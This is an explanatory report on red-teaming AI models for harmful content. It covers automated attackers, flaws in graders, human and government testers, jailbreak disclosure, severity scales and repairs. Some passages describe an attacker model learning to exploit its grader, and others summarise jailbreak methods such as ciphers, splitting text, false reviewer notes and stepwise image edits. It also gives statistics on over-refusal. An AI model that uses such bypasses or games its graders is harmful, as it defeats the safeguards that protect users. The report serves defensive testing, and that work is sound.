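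The June 2026 study *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found a similar difference for harmful content. It used HackAgent, an automated red-teaming framework, to try four families of attack on 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. A panel of three other models re-examined every apparent success, and the study counted only those that a majority confirmed. Both models resisted most attacks, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, so a test that used only a library of old disguises would have found almost no failures.

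Adaptive attacks are too slow to run easily after every change. To shorten testing, Anthropic used a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Anvil starts with that strategy and adapts it. Tests took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the defence in the same order as the full search. A developer could run the library after each update and keep the full search for larger changes, since sessions that start from old strategies are less likely to find new ones.

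### A result depends on the attacker and the grader

Anthropic found that Anvil generally succeeded more often when it ran on a stronger Claude model. A test that finds no failures therefore becomes weaker evidence of safety whenever a better model comes out, because real attackers will soon be able to use that model or one like it.

This also complicates comparisons over time. If a developer upgrades its product and its attacker in the same month and the success rate stays at 10 percent, the product may well have become safer, but the better attacker hides the improvement. The developer can check by running the new attacker on the old version of the product too.

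An attacker that learns from a grader can also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The AutoRISE team nearly ran into this problem with its first grading instructions, which came from an established benchmark and tended to mark an answer as harmful if it merely discussed a dangerous subject. In a check against 1,100 answers labelled by people, about a third of the answers marked as harmful were not. An agent rewarded on that basis could have raised its score by getting models to talk about weapons in general terms. New instructions to judge whether an answer would help someone do harm cut the share of harmful verdicts that were wrong to about 9 percent, though the judges also missed a few more real failures.

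The judges' error rate may be higher than 9 percent in a long search. The team measured it on ordinary collections of answers, but an attacker that has spent thirty rounds trying to score well with the same three judges will have produced unusually many answers that they misjudge.

A panel of judges helps if the judges make different mistakes. If each of three judges wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless answers as harmful, and their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only about 0.7 percent. If they all make the same errors, the panel is no better than one judge. This is a good reason to use judges from different companies, as AutoRISE did. Having a separate panel confirm the final successes, as the HackAgent study did, is safer still because the attacker never gets feedback from that panel.

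CART has a related weakness because it uses the Judge's scores to decide where to search next. Zhang and colleagues found that the models best at inventing tests were not always reliable judges, and that different pairings of Challenger and Judge led to different failures. When a second model reviewed the verdicts, it largely agreed on whether the target had failed but less on how serious the failure was. An error in severity could direct the rest of the search to the wrong category, and correcting the final failure rate would not fix that.

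### Ordinary users and other languages

Nearly all the strong results concern attackers seeking something specific, such as an answer about a pathogen, a working cyberattack or a page of hidden reasoning. AutoRISE's eight categories include self-harm and hate speech, but its agent disguised many of the prompts it invented as official paperwork, so they don't resemble what a distressed teenager would write.

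*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) offers a more promising approach for everyday harm. Its program searches for categories of ordinary questions that make a model violate the written description of how it should behave. Each category is stated in plain language and is general enough that real users would send questions that fit it. For a chatbot's content policy, a category might be "requests for exercise plans from people who mention skipping meals". A developer could write a hundred examples, test them, and look for similar conversations in live use. A strangely worded jailbreak that no one else would type is much less useful for this purpose.

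There is little evidence on languages other than English. Anvil's researchers can suggest that it try a foreign language, and CART's Challenger can vary the language of a test, but in both cases this is mainly a way to find weaknesses. These tests don't show whether someone who asks about suicide in Amharic gets as careful an answer as someone who asks in English.

Automated testing of pictures, sound and video has also fallen behind. FLIRT attacked an image generator in 2023, but AutoRISE, CART and Anvil were built to test models that answer in text or use tools. The loop would work the same way for the image editor, but its team would have to supply a grader that can distinguish harmless pictures of real people from degrading ones, and run it on thousands of pictures.

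### Who can run an automated attacker

The strongest automated attackers belong to the companies whose products they test. OpenAI uses one called GPT-Red to make its models more resistant to prompt injection. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company kept the system in-house because it is too effective to release. That is a sensible precaution, but it also means that outsiders can't use the tool to check OpenAI's work.

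Outside testers also can't easily build their own Anvil from the public version of Claude. When Anthropic left the attacker model's normal safeguards on, the safeguards blocked 97 percent of the red-teaming sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. Those safeguards can't distinguish a researcher who wants to report a jailbreak from a criminal who wants to use one. Outside testers can use an open model without such safeguards, but the best open models are some months behind, and a weaker attacker will find fewer failures.

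University groups and small companies can run serious tests for ordinary harmful content soon after a model's launch. AutoRISE used only publicly available commercial models, with no special hardware or human labelling, and the HackAgent study appeared within a week of the date on Fable 5's system card. For the most dangerous subjects, where safeguards are strictest, these groups would need the developer to give them an attacker model with its safeguards off, under close supervision.

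## Working with human testers and outside researchers

Automated attackers can find jailbreaks faster than people can, but a developer still needs people to decide what to look for and judge whether an answer is harmful. Some of these testers should come from outside the company, because its own staff tend to share the same blind spots and have an interest in good results.

### What people add

Bullwinkel and colleagues think language models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. If a chatbot gives careful-sounding but dangerous advice on mixing two drugs, a pharmacist would notice the danger, but a general-purpose grader might not.

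Local knowledge is just as hard to replace. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no single internal team has all the language skills and regional knowledge needed to find many of the most serious failures. If the image-editing assistant draws a man holding a machete outside a house, a reviewer in California may see a farmer, while someone from a country with a history of ethnic massacres may see a threat.

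People also have to decide the ambiguous cases. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she hasn't eaten for two days and asks how many calories are in an apple. Giving the number breaks no obvious rule. One specialist in eating disorders might call that answer a failure, while another might worry that a refusal would end the conversation. Such disagreement often means the content policy is unclear, and the developer should settle it before an automated grader applies one interpretation to many conversations. Reviewers in Ganguli and colleagues' study agreed poorly on which attacks had succeeded, so one person's verdict isn't enough. Two people can rate each ambiguous reply separately and send their disagreements to whoever writes the policy.

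### Choosing the testers

The main groups of testers have different strengths. The table describes typical arrangements, and individual contracts vary a lot.

| Testers | Access | Cost to the developer | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Unreleased models, safeguards and records | Salaries all year | Low | High, and they can retest a fix the same day |
| Contractors | Usually a test version | Hourly pay | Low, since the developer sets the tasks | Lasts as long as the contract |
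| Government testers | Sometimes as deep as staff | Mainly staff time | High, though politics can interfere | Can last for years |
| Open contests | A public product or a demo | Prizes and the time to check entries | Moderate, since sponsors often set the goals | Days or weeks |
| Bug bounties | Often the same as a customer's | Payment for results, plus checking | Moderate, since the developer grades the reports | From weeks to all year |
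| University researchers | Usually the public product | Little or nothing, or a gift | High | Depends on grants |

Contests and bounties work best when success is easy to define. A tester who gets a forbidden answer about a pathogen can submit it and claim the prize. It's much harder to write a prize rule for a chatbot that slowly makes a lonely person more isolated, and participants will spend their time on whatever pays. To test how a chatbot treats distressed and ordinary users, a developer will usually do better to hire clinicians and local reviewers by the hour.

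### Two tests of the same defence

Two tests that Anthropic reported in early 2025 had very different results. Both targeted Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of safety classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model writes their training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as it is being written and can stop it partway.

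Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that for the private test, which came first, Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people. About 183 took an active part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many it answered. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. Anthropic told the testers how the defence was built, and for most of the programme they could submit a report, learn which answers had counted, and try again.

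None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing (90 percent confidence interval: about 3,200 to 7,400). Anthropic paid $95,000, or roughly $20 per hour.

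Even these partial successes were often weaker than they looked. The best reports mainly exploited the grader. Some testers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points for loosely related facts. One report that seemed to answer everything depended on a mistake in the surrounding software, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The software kept sending users up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

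The prototype was also far too strict to release, since it refused about 44 percent of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic then developed versions that refused much less.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge on a demo with eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

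A defence that had survived thousands of hours of testing fell within about a week in the public challenge, but the two results are more compatible than they seem. If each public participant had a 1 in 339 chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the rate observed, a group of 183 similar people would find none 58 percent of the time. Counting the borderline case as a success lowers this to 34 percent. Anthropic could have made a similar calculation before the challenge. With no successes among 183 testers, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 1.6 percent per tester. At that rate, five or six of the next 339 would succeed on average.

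This arithmetic wrongly treats testers as interchangeable. The outcome of a jailbreak contest depends on its best few participants, so one unusually talented person can matter more than a hundred others. The system being tested probably changed too, because a demo that refused nearly half of ordinary requests would have revealed little about a usable product. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from new people and how much from a less strict classifier. To find out, Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same system and questions.

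Hours of testing are a rough measure of effort. Sharma and colleagues point out that their testers were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. Results also depended on the question. At the half-detail standard, only four reports contained answers to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. A developer who announces that a system survived 3,000 hours of testing should also say how many people took part, what they could see, and how far the best of them got.

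Anthropic has since had HackerOne participants, two government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI attack versions of the next system, which Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

### Keeping skilled people interested

Gray Swan opened its Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models, in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that participants in the first contest broke some open models within minutes, and that clever participants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne.

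Gray Swan relaunched the site on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, worth $300,000 and sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until early November. Participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, which takes more technical skill than persuading a chatbot to give a forbidden answer. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. About 15,000 people have joined the Arena's online community, but he said keeping them engaged had taken a lot of effort. The new site offers beginners' challenges all year and a route to paid testing.

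The shift towards agents makes sense for companies worried about their software being hijacked. It helps less with content safety, where a lawyer's skill with words is still useful and prize money is harder to find.

In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Through it, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for their own safety research, and it is building a network of specialists in particular languages, cultures and types of attack who can join its tests. The gifts have no conditions, which helps the researchers stay independent but means that none of them has to test a Microsoft product. The gifts are also small. Pistorius (2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, which would pay for a few months of one researcher's time at most. The specialist network looks more likely to find failures in Microsoft's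 products, if Microsoft keeps using it after the launch.

### What government testers can do

Government institutes can get much more access to a system than contest participants. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of its classifiers before release. It also gave them models with every level of protection, from none to the full set, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past each added safeguard. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, the design documents, the known weaknesses, and the detailed content policy. At critical times the teams were in touch daily.

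With this access, the testers found that a false note saying a person had already reviewed the material could get a request past an early classifier. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the defence instead of blocking that one attack. The institutes also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was universal and effective.

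Anthropic wrote this account itself and gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much safer the classifiers became. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own product. The redesign is also a good argument for repeated testing, because testers found problems both before and after release and could return to later versions. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams find subtler attacks that take a long time to develop.

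Other developers have similar arrangements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced joint work on adversarial testing methods, including shared datasets and reproducible workflows. Government testing leaves a gap in content safety. The institutes' greatest expertise is in national security, so their results provide little evidence about how a chatbot treats a teenager with an eating disorder.

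Outside testers' access to models also depends on politics. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI. In October 2026 it reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A developer that relied on AISI for its only independent test could have lost that test for reasons unrelated to safety.

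### Reporting a flaw from outside

People outside any testing programme find many flaws by accident. Software companies have an established process for handling these, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the company privately, gives it a few months to fix the flaw, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can inform them all. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC in the United States, has done this since 1988.

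The routine needs some changes for AI safeguards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, though they can be easy to exploit. A jailbreak may work on three tries out of ten, may stop working after an update the finder doesn't know about, and may also work on a competitor's model. A useful report therefore includes the whole conversation, the date, the product version and the number of attempts. It may also contain material dangerous to share.

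In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI published joint advice, *From bugs to bypasses*. It covers what Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, calls safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies want developers to define the scope clearly, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. They warn that sorting the reports can take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They leave some of the hardest questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and what to do about attacks that work on several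 companies' models.

A year later, practice was well behind the advice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To report weapons-related jailbreaks to either company, testers had to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement that could bind them indefinitely, even after a fix. A tester whose jailbreak also worked on another company's model might not be free to warn that company. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 was much more open and required no such agreement.

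Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and that users should report them inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method used to get it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak and included partly redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

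Both writers have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Their complaint about secrecy is strongest for flaws the developer has already fixed, since some secrecy before a fix clearly protects the public. As a compromise, they propose letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and inform governments and other affected developers immediately. They also want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and publish how long each company takes to respond.

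*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) made a related proposal for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. It counts more than jailbreaks as flaws, which is important for harmful content. A person who notices that a chatbot encourages dieting in thin teenagers hasn't bypassed any safeguard and would have nothing to submit to most bounties. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released part of such a system, a free tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports to CERT/CC. It is at an early stage and will only work if developers respond.

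### When testing breaks the law

Testing for harmful output usually means asking a model for it, which can violate the developer's terms of use. A researcher may lose an account or face legal action. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, asked companies in an open letter to promise legal and technical protection for research done in good faith. This "safe harbor" would stop a company from suing or banning researchers who follow its rules, but the company could not give them permission to break criminal law.

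The problem is most serious for sexual images of children. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating or possessing such images is already illegal, even when AI generates them. The image editor's team avoids the offence by testing with image generation switched off, so it can't learn what the image model would produce if a request got through.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government can attach conditions and fees to the authorisation, and can make it a crime to break the conditions. An earlier government announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

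This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but the Act alone doesn't protect anyone. Ministers must first make regulations setting out the defence, and Parliament must approve those regulations under the procedure described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). Ministers must then authorise each tester. Until then, a developer should assume that the old risk remains. A UK defence also wouldn't protect a colleague who ran the same test in another country.

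The Act's list of offences also includes creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image of an adult. The image editor's launch plan had testers try to obtain sexualised pictures of 200 public figures, none of whom had agreed. In the UK that test could be illegal if it went far enough. The team could use consenting adult volunteers instead, or have the system stop before it draws the picture and record only whether the request would have gone through. Either way, it should ask a lawyer before testing starts.

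### Protecting the people who test

Red teamers may see far more disturbing material than other employees. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise organisations to let testers stop when they need to and to provide mental-health support. Testers may also have to write as an abuser or as someone planning suicide, which could be harder on them than reading such messages.

There is little direct evidence on how much adversarial testing harms the testers. Ganguli and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about offensive content and told them to stay within their own tolerance. The workers they surveyed had generally enjoyed the task. This is reassuring about people who choose to write text attacks, but those who found the task upsetting had probably left, and the task did not involve looking at pictures of abuse.

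Research on content moderators, who review harmful posts, gives some guidance on how to show testers harmful images. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan changed how images appeared to moderators during their normal work and measured their mood, speed and accuracy. Showing the images in greyscale significantly reduced their emotional effect, while blurring them completely made the job difficult. The study measured mood, so it can't show whether greyscale prevents lasting trauma, but the change is simple, and a reviewer who needs to see colour can easily reverse it.

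The image editor's team could show test images small and in greyscale by default. It could also have an automated grader handle the clear cases, so that people see fewer pictures. People would still review the ambiguous ones, which may include some of the worst, so the team should limit the hours anyone spends on them and let people decline subjects such as child abuse. Staff can talk to a colleague or manager afterwards, but contest participants and bounty hunters often work alone at home, so organisers could give them the same warnings staff receive and a counsellor to contact.

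## Grading, fixing and retesting what is found

A bounty report or a flagged conversation usually gives the developer only one example of a failure. Before fixing it, the developer needs to know how reliably it happens and which part of the product allowed it.

### Reproducing a failure

Suppose someone reports that the image-editing assistant turned an ordinary photograph of a colleague into a sexualised picture after a series of small changes to the clothing. The team repeats the sequence on the same version of the product, using photographs of consenting adult volunteers, and it produces a sexualised picture in 6 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. The results still show that the failure is repeatable, and they give the team a starting rate to compare with the rate after the repair.

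Next, the team varies the sequence to find the cause. If the attack works with other photographs and other wording but fails when all the changes arrive in one request, it probably works because the classifier checks each request separately.

The team also tries the same request on older models, competitors' products and free tools. This comparison shows how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers already have, though it matters little for the fake picture.

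A dangerous failure needs a response before all this work is done. Once a few attempts have confirmed the failure, the developer can switch off edits to photographs of people and finish the analysis afterwards.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Developers had no common way to grade jailbreaks before 2026. In the middle of that year Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Graders score each one on four axes:

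| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Other tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a big speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
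| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, could not be fixed quickly, or became more dangerous when combined with other open findings. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

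Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would rate as serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

In a hypothetical finding, a tester talks a coding assistant that normally refuses to write exploits into writing working ones for a common type of website flaw. The assistant succeeds on nine of ten test sites and an older public model succeeds on seven, so the capability gain is small. Breadth is fairly low because the technique works on many sites but only one type of flaw. Ease of weaponisation is high because the technique works on the first try. Discoverability is zero because the tester has told only the developer. A provisional level of low (CJS-1) seems about right.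 If the tester posted the technique online, discoverability would rise to its maximum and the level might rise to medium.

Adding up the scores can overrate a jailbreak that gives a slight capability gain but is broad, easy and public. A far more dangerous one may start with a low total because it is narrow, laborious and secret. Graders can raise the level of a jailbreak that is underrated, but the draft has no procedure for lowering the level of one that is overrated.

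The scale is explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* CVSS belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US nonprofit, and security teams use it to decide which software flaws to fix first. Its scores run from 0 to 10 and fall into five bands with the same names as the CJS levels. Both systems combine how easy an attack is with how much damage it could do.

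CVSS and CJS differ most in how they measure damage. A CVSS base score reflects what an attacker could do to the affected computers, such as reading or altering their data, and it doesn't fall when attackers acquire other ways to do the same thing. Log4Shell received the maximum base score of 10 in 2021 and still has it. A CJS level reflects what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, so it goes out of date as those tools improve. A team therefore has to record when it made the comparison and with which models.

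Other scales use different criteria. In *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI, describes a score from 0 to 10 that takes account of how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, how easily someone could redirect it to other forbidden requests, and how closely the output matches the request. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another CVSS-style rating in November, based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

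A common scale would also make it easier to check a developer's grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that AI companies assess reports in private and have an incentive to play down their severity. An outside researcher can run the same request on other public models and use the results to dispute the score for capability gain.

### Grading harassment, self-harm and sexual images

The CJS scale is about cyberattacks, so it works badly for most of the harms in a content policy. For example, "nudification" apps already make pictures like the image editor's fake one, so the capability gain would be close to zero and the finding could be rated CJS-0, the same as no jailbreak at all. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, similarly argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS suits many AI security findings but that safety findings need customer-specific scoring.

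A team could replace the four axes as follows:

| Draft axis | Why it fails | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output hurts someone even if other products would have made it | Severity of the harm to the person affected |
| Breadth | It counts targets and types of attack instead of people | Number of people exposed, with extra weight for children and people in distress |
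| Ease of weaponisation | Often nothing more has to happen once the output exists | How hard the harm is to undo |
| Discoverability | People can trigger the failure without looking for it | How often the failure happens in ordinary use |

Some of the old grading axes are still slightly useful for deliberate harassment, where it matters whether a teenager could carry out the attack without any skill. The axes fail almost completely for self-harm, because a user who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and gets a reply encouraging them has gained no capability, needs no technique and has nothing to weaponise.

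The fake picture rates as urgent on the replacement axes. The harm is severe and nearly impossible to undo once the picture has spread. Anyone with a photograph online could be a victim. The team doesn't yet know how often users try this, but its tests suggest the attempt works nearly a third of the time. A sexual image of a child should get the highest grade on the first confirmed case, whatever the other scores.

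The severity axis needs written examples for each level, or reviewers will disagree about what a 3 or a 5 means. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), on a family of small language models, used a scale from 0 for no harm to 7 for severe harm. It reported the share of replies at or above a cut-off, but the cut-off differed between tests. When testers asked the smallest model to produce harmful content, 0.7 percent of samples scored 3 or more, while in the jailbreak test 12.3 percent scored 1 or more. A reader who missed the different cut-offs would conclude that jailbreaks were about 18 times as successful.

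### Choosing a repair

After grading the failure, the developer chooses between repairs that differ greatly in speed and side effects. In the table, the times for a classifier update come from Anthropic, and the rest are rough estimates.

| Repair | Time needed | Main weakness | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Users can often word their way around it | May alter unrelated answers |
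| Update a classifier | Hours to build, up to about ten days to release | New variants may get through | Blocks more harmless requests |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | The behaviour may survive in other forms | Can change any answer, so the developer has to repeat the full evaluation |
| Withdraw the feature | Minutes to hours | Attackers may find another route | Every legitimate user loses it |

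A developer can make these repairs one after another. The image editor's developer might withdraw photograph editing on the first day, restore it a week later with a classifier that compares each edited picture with the original, and train the next model on the failures.

Phi-3 is a well-documented example of repair by retraining. Microsoft called its method a "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled safety examples, trained the model on them and ordinary data, and benchmarked the results. They then gave the most promising versions to a separate red team, which posed as unskilled users who asked directly for harmful content and as more determined users who tried known jailbreaks. The developers used the weaknesses the red team found to decide what went into the next round of training.

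After several rounds, the models gave 75 percent fewer harmful replies on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The developers had trained the models on problems that this same team reported, so the improvement against unfamiliar attackers was probably smaller. Role-play over several messages could still get Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the series, to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. The results are good evidence for repeating the cycle of attack and repair, but because these cycles took place before release, they provide little evidence about whether to do so before or after launch.

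### Repairing a jailbreak from a few examples

Retraining is too slow to stop a jailbreak that is already spreading. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking each new kind soon after seeing it.

Their method starts with one or a few successful attacks. A language model summarises the strategy behind an example and writes roughly 1,000 imitations aimed at other forbidden requests, a step the team called jailbreak proliferation. The defence then learns from these imitations and from harmless conversations. The team tested five defences against six jailbreak strategies on three models, all now old. They measured success against new attacks of the same kind and against altered versions that the defence had not seen, such as ones that encoded the request differently.

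Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, attacks of the same kind succeeded 99.6 percent less often and altered versions 93.6 percent less often. Automatically written text filters reduced successful attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold after one example, but were much weaker against altered versions. Adding a protective instruction to each user's message, the nearest equivalent to a prompt change, also made attacks succeed less often, but it helped less than retraining the classifier. Using more imitations helped a lot, and they are easy to produce.

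All five defences refused more harmless requests. The retrained classifier added the fewest refusals, partly because its training and test data came from the same collection of ordinary conversations. The experiment was also easier for the defence than real use would be, because Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and fixed the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was adapting to the new defence.

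Six months later, Anthropic was using the same idea for its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from human red teamers, split by date. Anthropic trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11 to 0.53 percent. This is a better test than a set of prepared variants because real people wrote the later attacks, though they were not attacking the repaired classifier.

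The new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to build and another one to two hours to evaluate, but releasing it could take days. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to develop a new kind of defence against attacks that expose a fundamental weakness. It would choose between these responses based on how widely known the jailbreak was, how much an attacker could obtain with it, what resources the repair would require, and how the repair would affect legitimate users.

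Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available about 10 to 20 percent of the time, or less. That share depends on how often such jailbreaks appear and how long each one keeps working. If a new one appears every 30 days and the developer takes three days to notice and block it, one is available 10 percent of the time. Cutting the three days to one and a half would reduce that share as much as making jailbreaks half as common, and may be much easier.

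### What a repair costs other users

The faster repair made the classifier block more harmless questions. On one set of advanced biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought training on more harmless biology material could probably undo much of this increase.

Whether such a price is worth paying depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives a million advanced biology questions, of which 100 are attacks. At Anthropic's rates, the repair would stop about ten more successful attacks and block about 36,000 more harmless questions, or roughly 3,400 for each attack stopped. That may be acceptable for biological weapons. It would be absurd for crude jokes, and for self-harm it could do damage of its own if the people refused were looking for help. (Ordinary questions are further from the forbidden subject than these were, so the real number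 of mistaken blocks should be much lower.)

The Phi-3 developers measured the same trade-off with XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5 percent of the harmful prompts but also 26.4 percent of the harmless ones. For Phi-3-medium, the figures were 79 percent and 12.4 percent. Meta's similar-sized Llama 3 refused 81.5 percent of the harmful prompts and only 2.4 percent of the harmless ones. Much of Phi-3's over-refusal was therefore avoidable. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced a public index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

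### Retesting

The retest begins with the original attack. If the image editor's team runs the sequence another 20 times and it never works, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The team needs about 300 clean runs to bring that upper bound down to 1 percent. It could easily stop too early, because 20 clean runs look like proof when the attack used to work nearly a third of the time.

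The team then tries variants of the attack that the people who made the repair have not seen, and uses an automated attacker to search for ways around the repair. It also tests harmless requests that resemble the attack. For the image editor, these might include shortening a sleeve, trying on a swimsuit for an online shop, or removing a coat from a holiday photograph. If the new classifier blocks a large share of these requests, the repair has created a new failure. When the repair passes, the team adds both the attack and the harmless requests to the regression suite.

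### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Nearly all of these steps took place in public for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The dispute was about help with cyberattacks, so it shows more about how developers and governments handle a finding than about harmful text or pictures.

In the weeks before the launch on 9 June, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, none found a universal jailbreak, and the company said at launch that it expected narrower ones. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, and this "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier launch.

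On the same day, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. A broad bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have given the public abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

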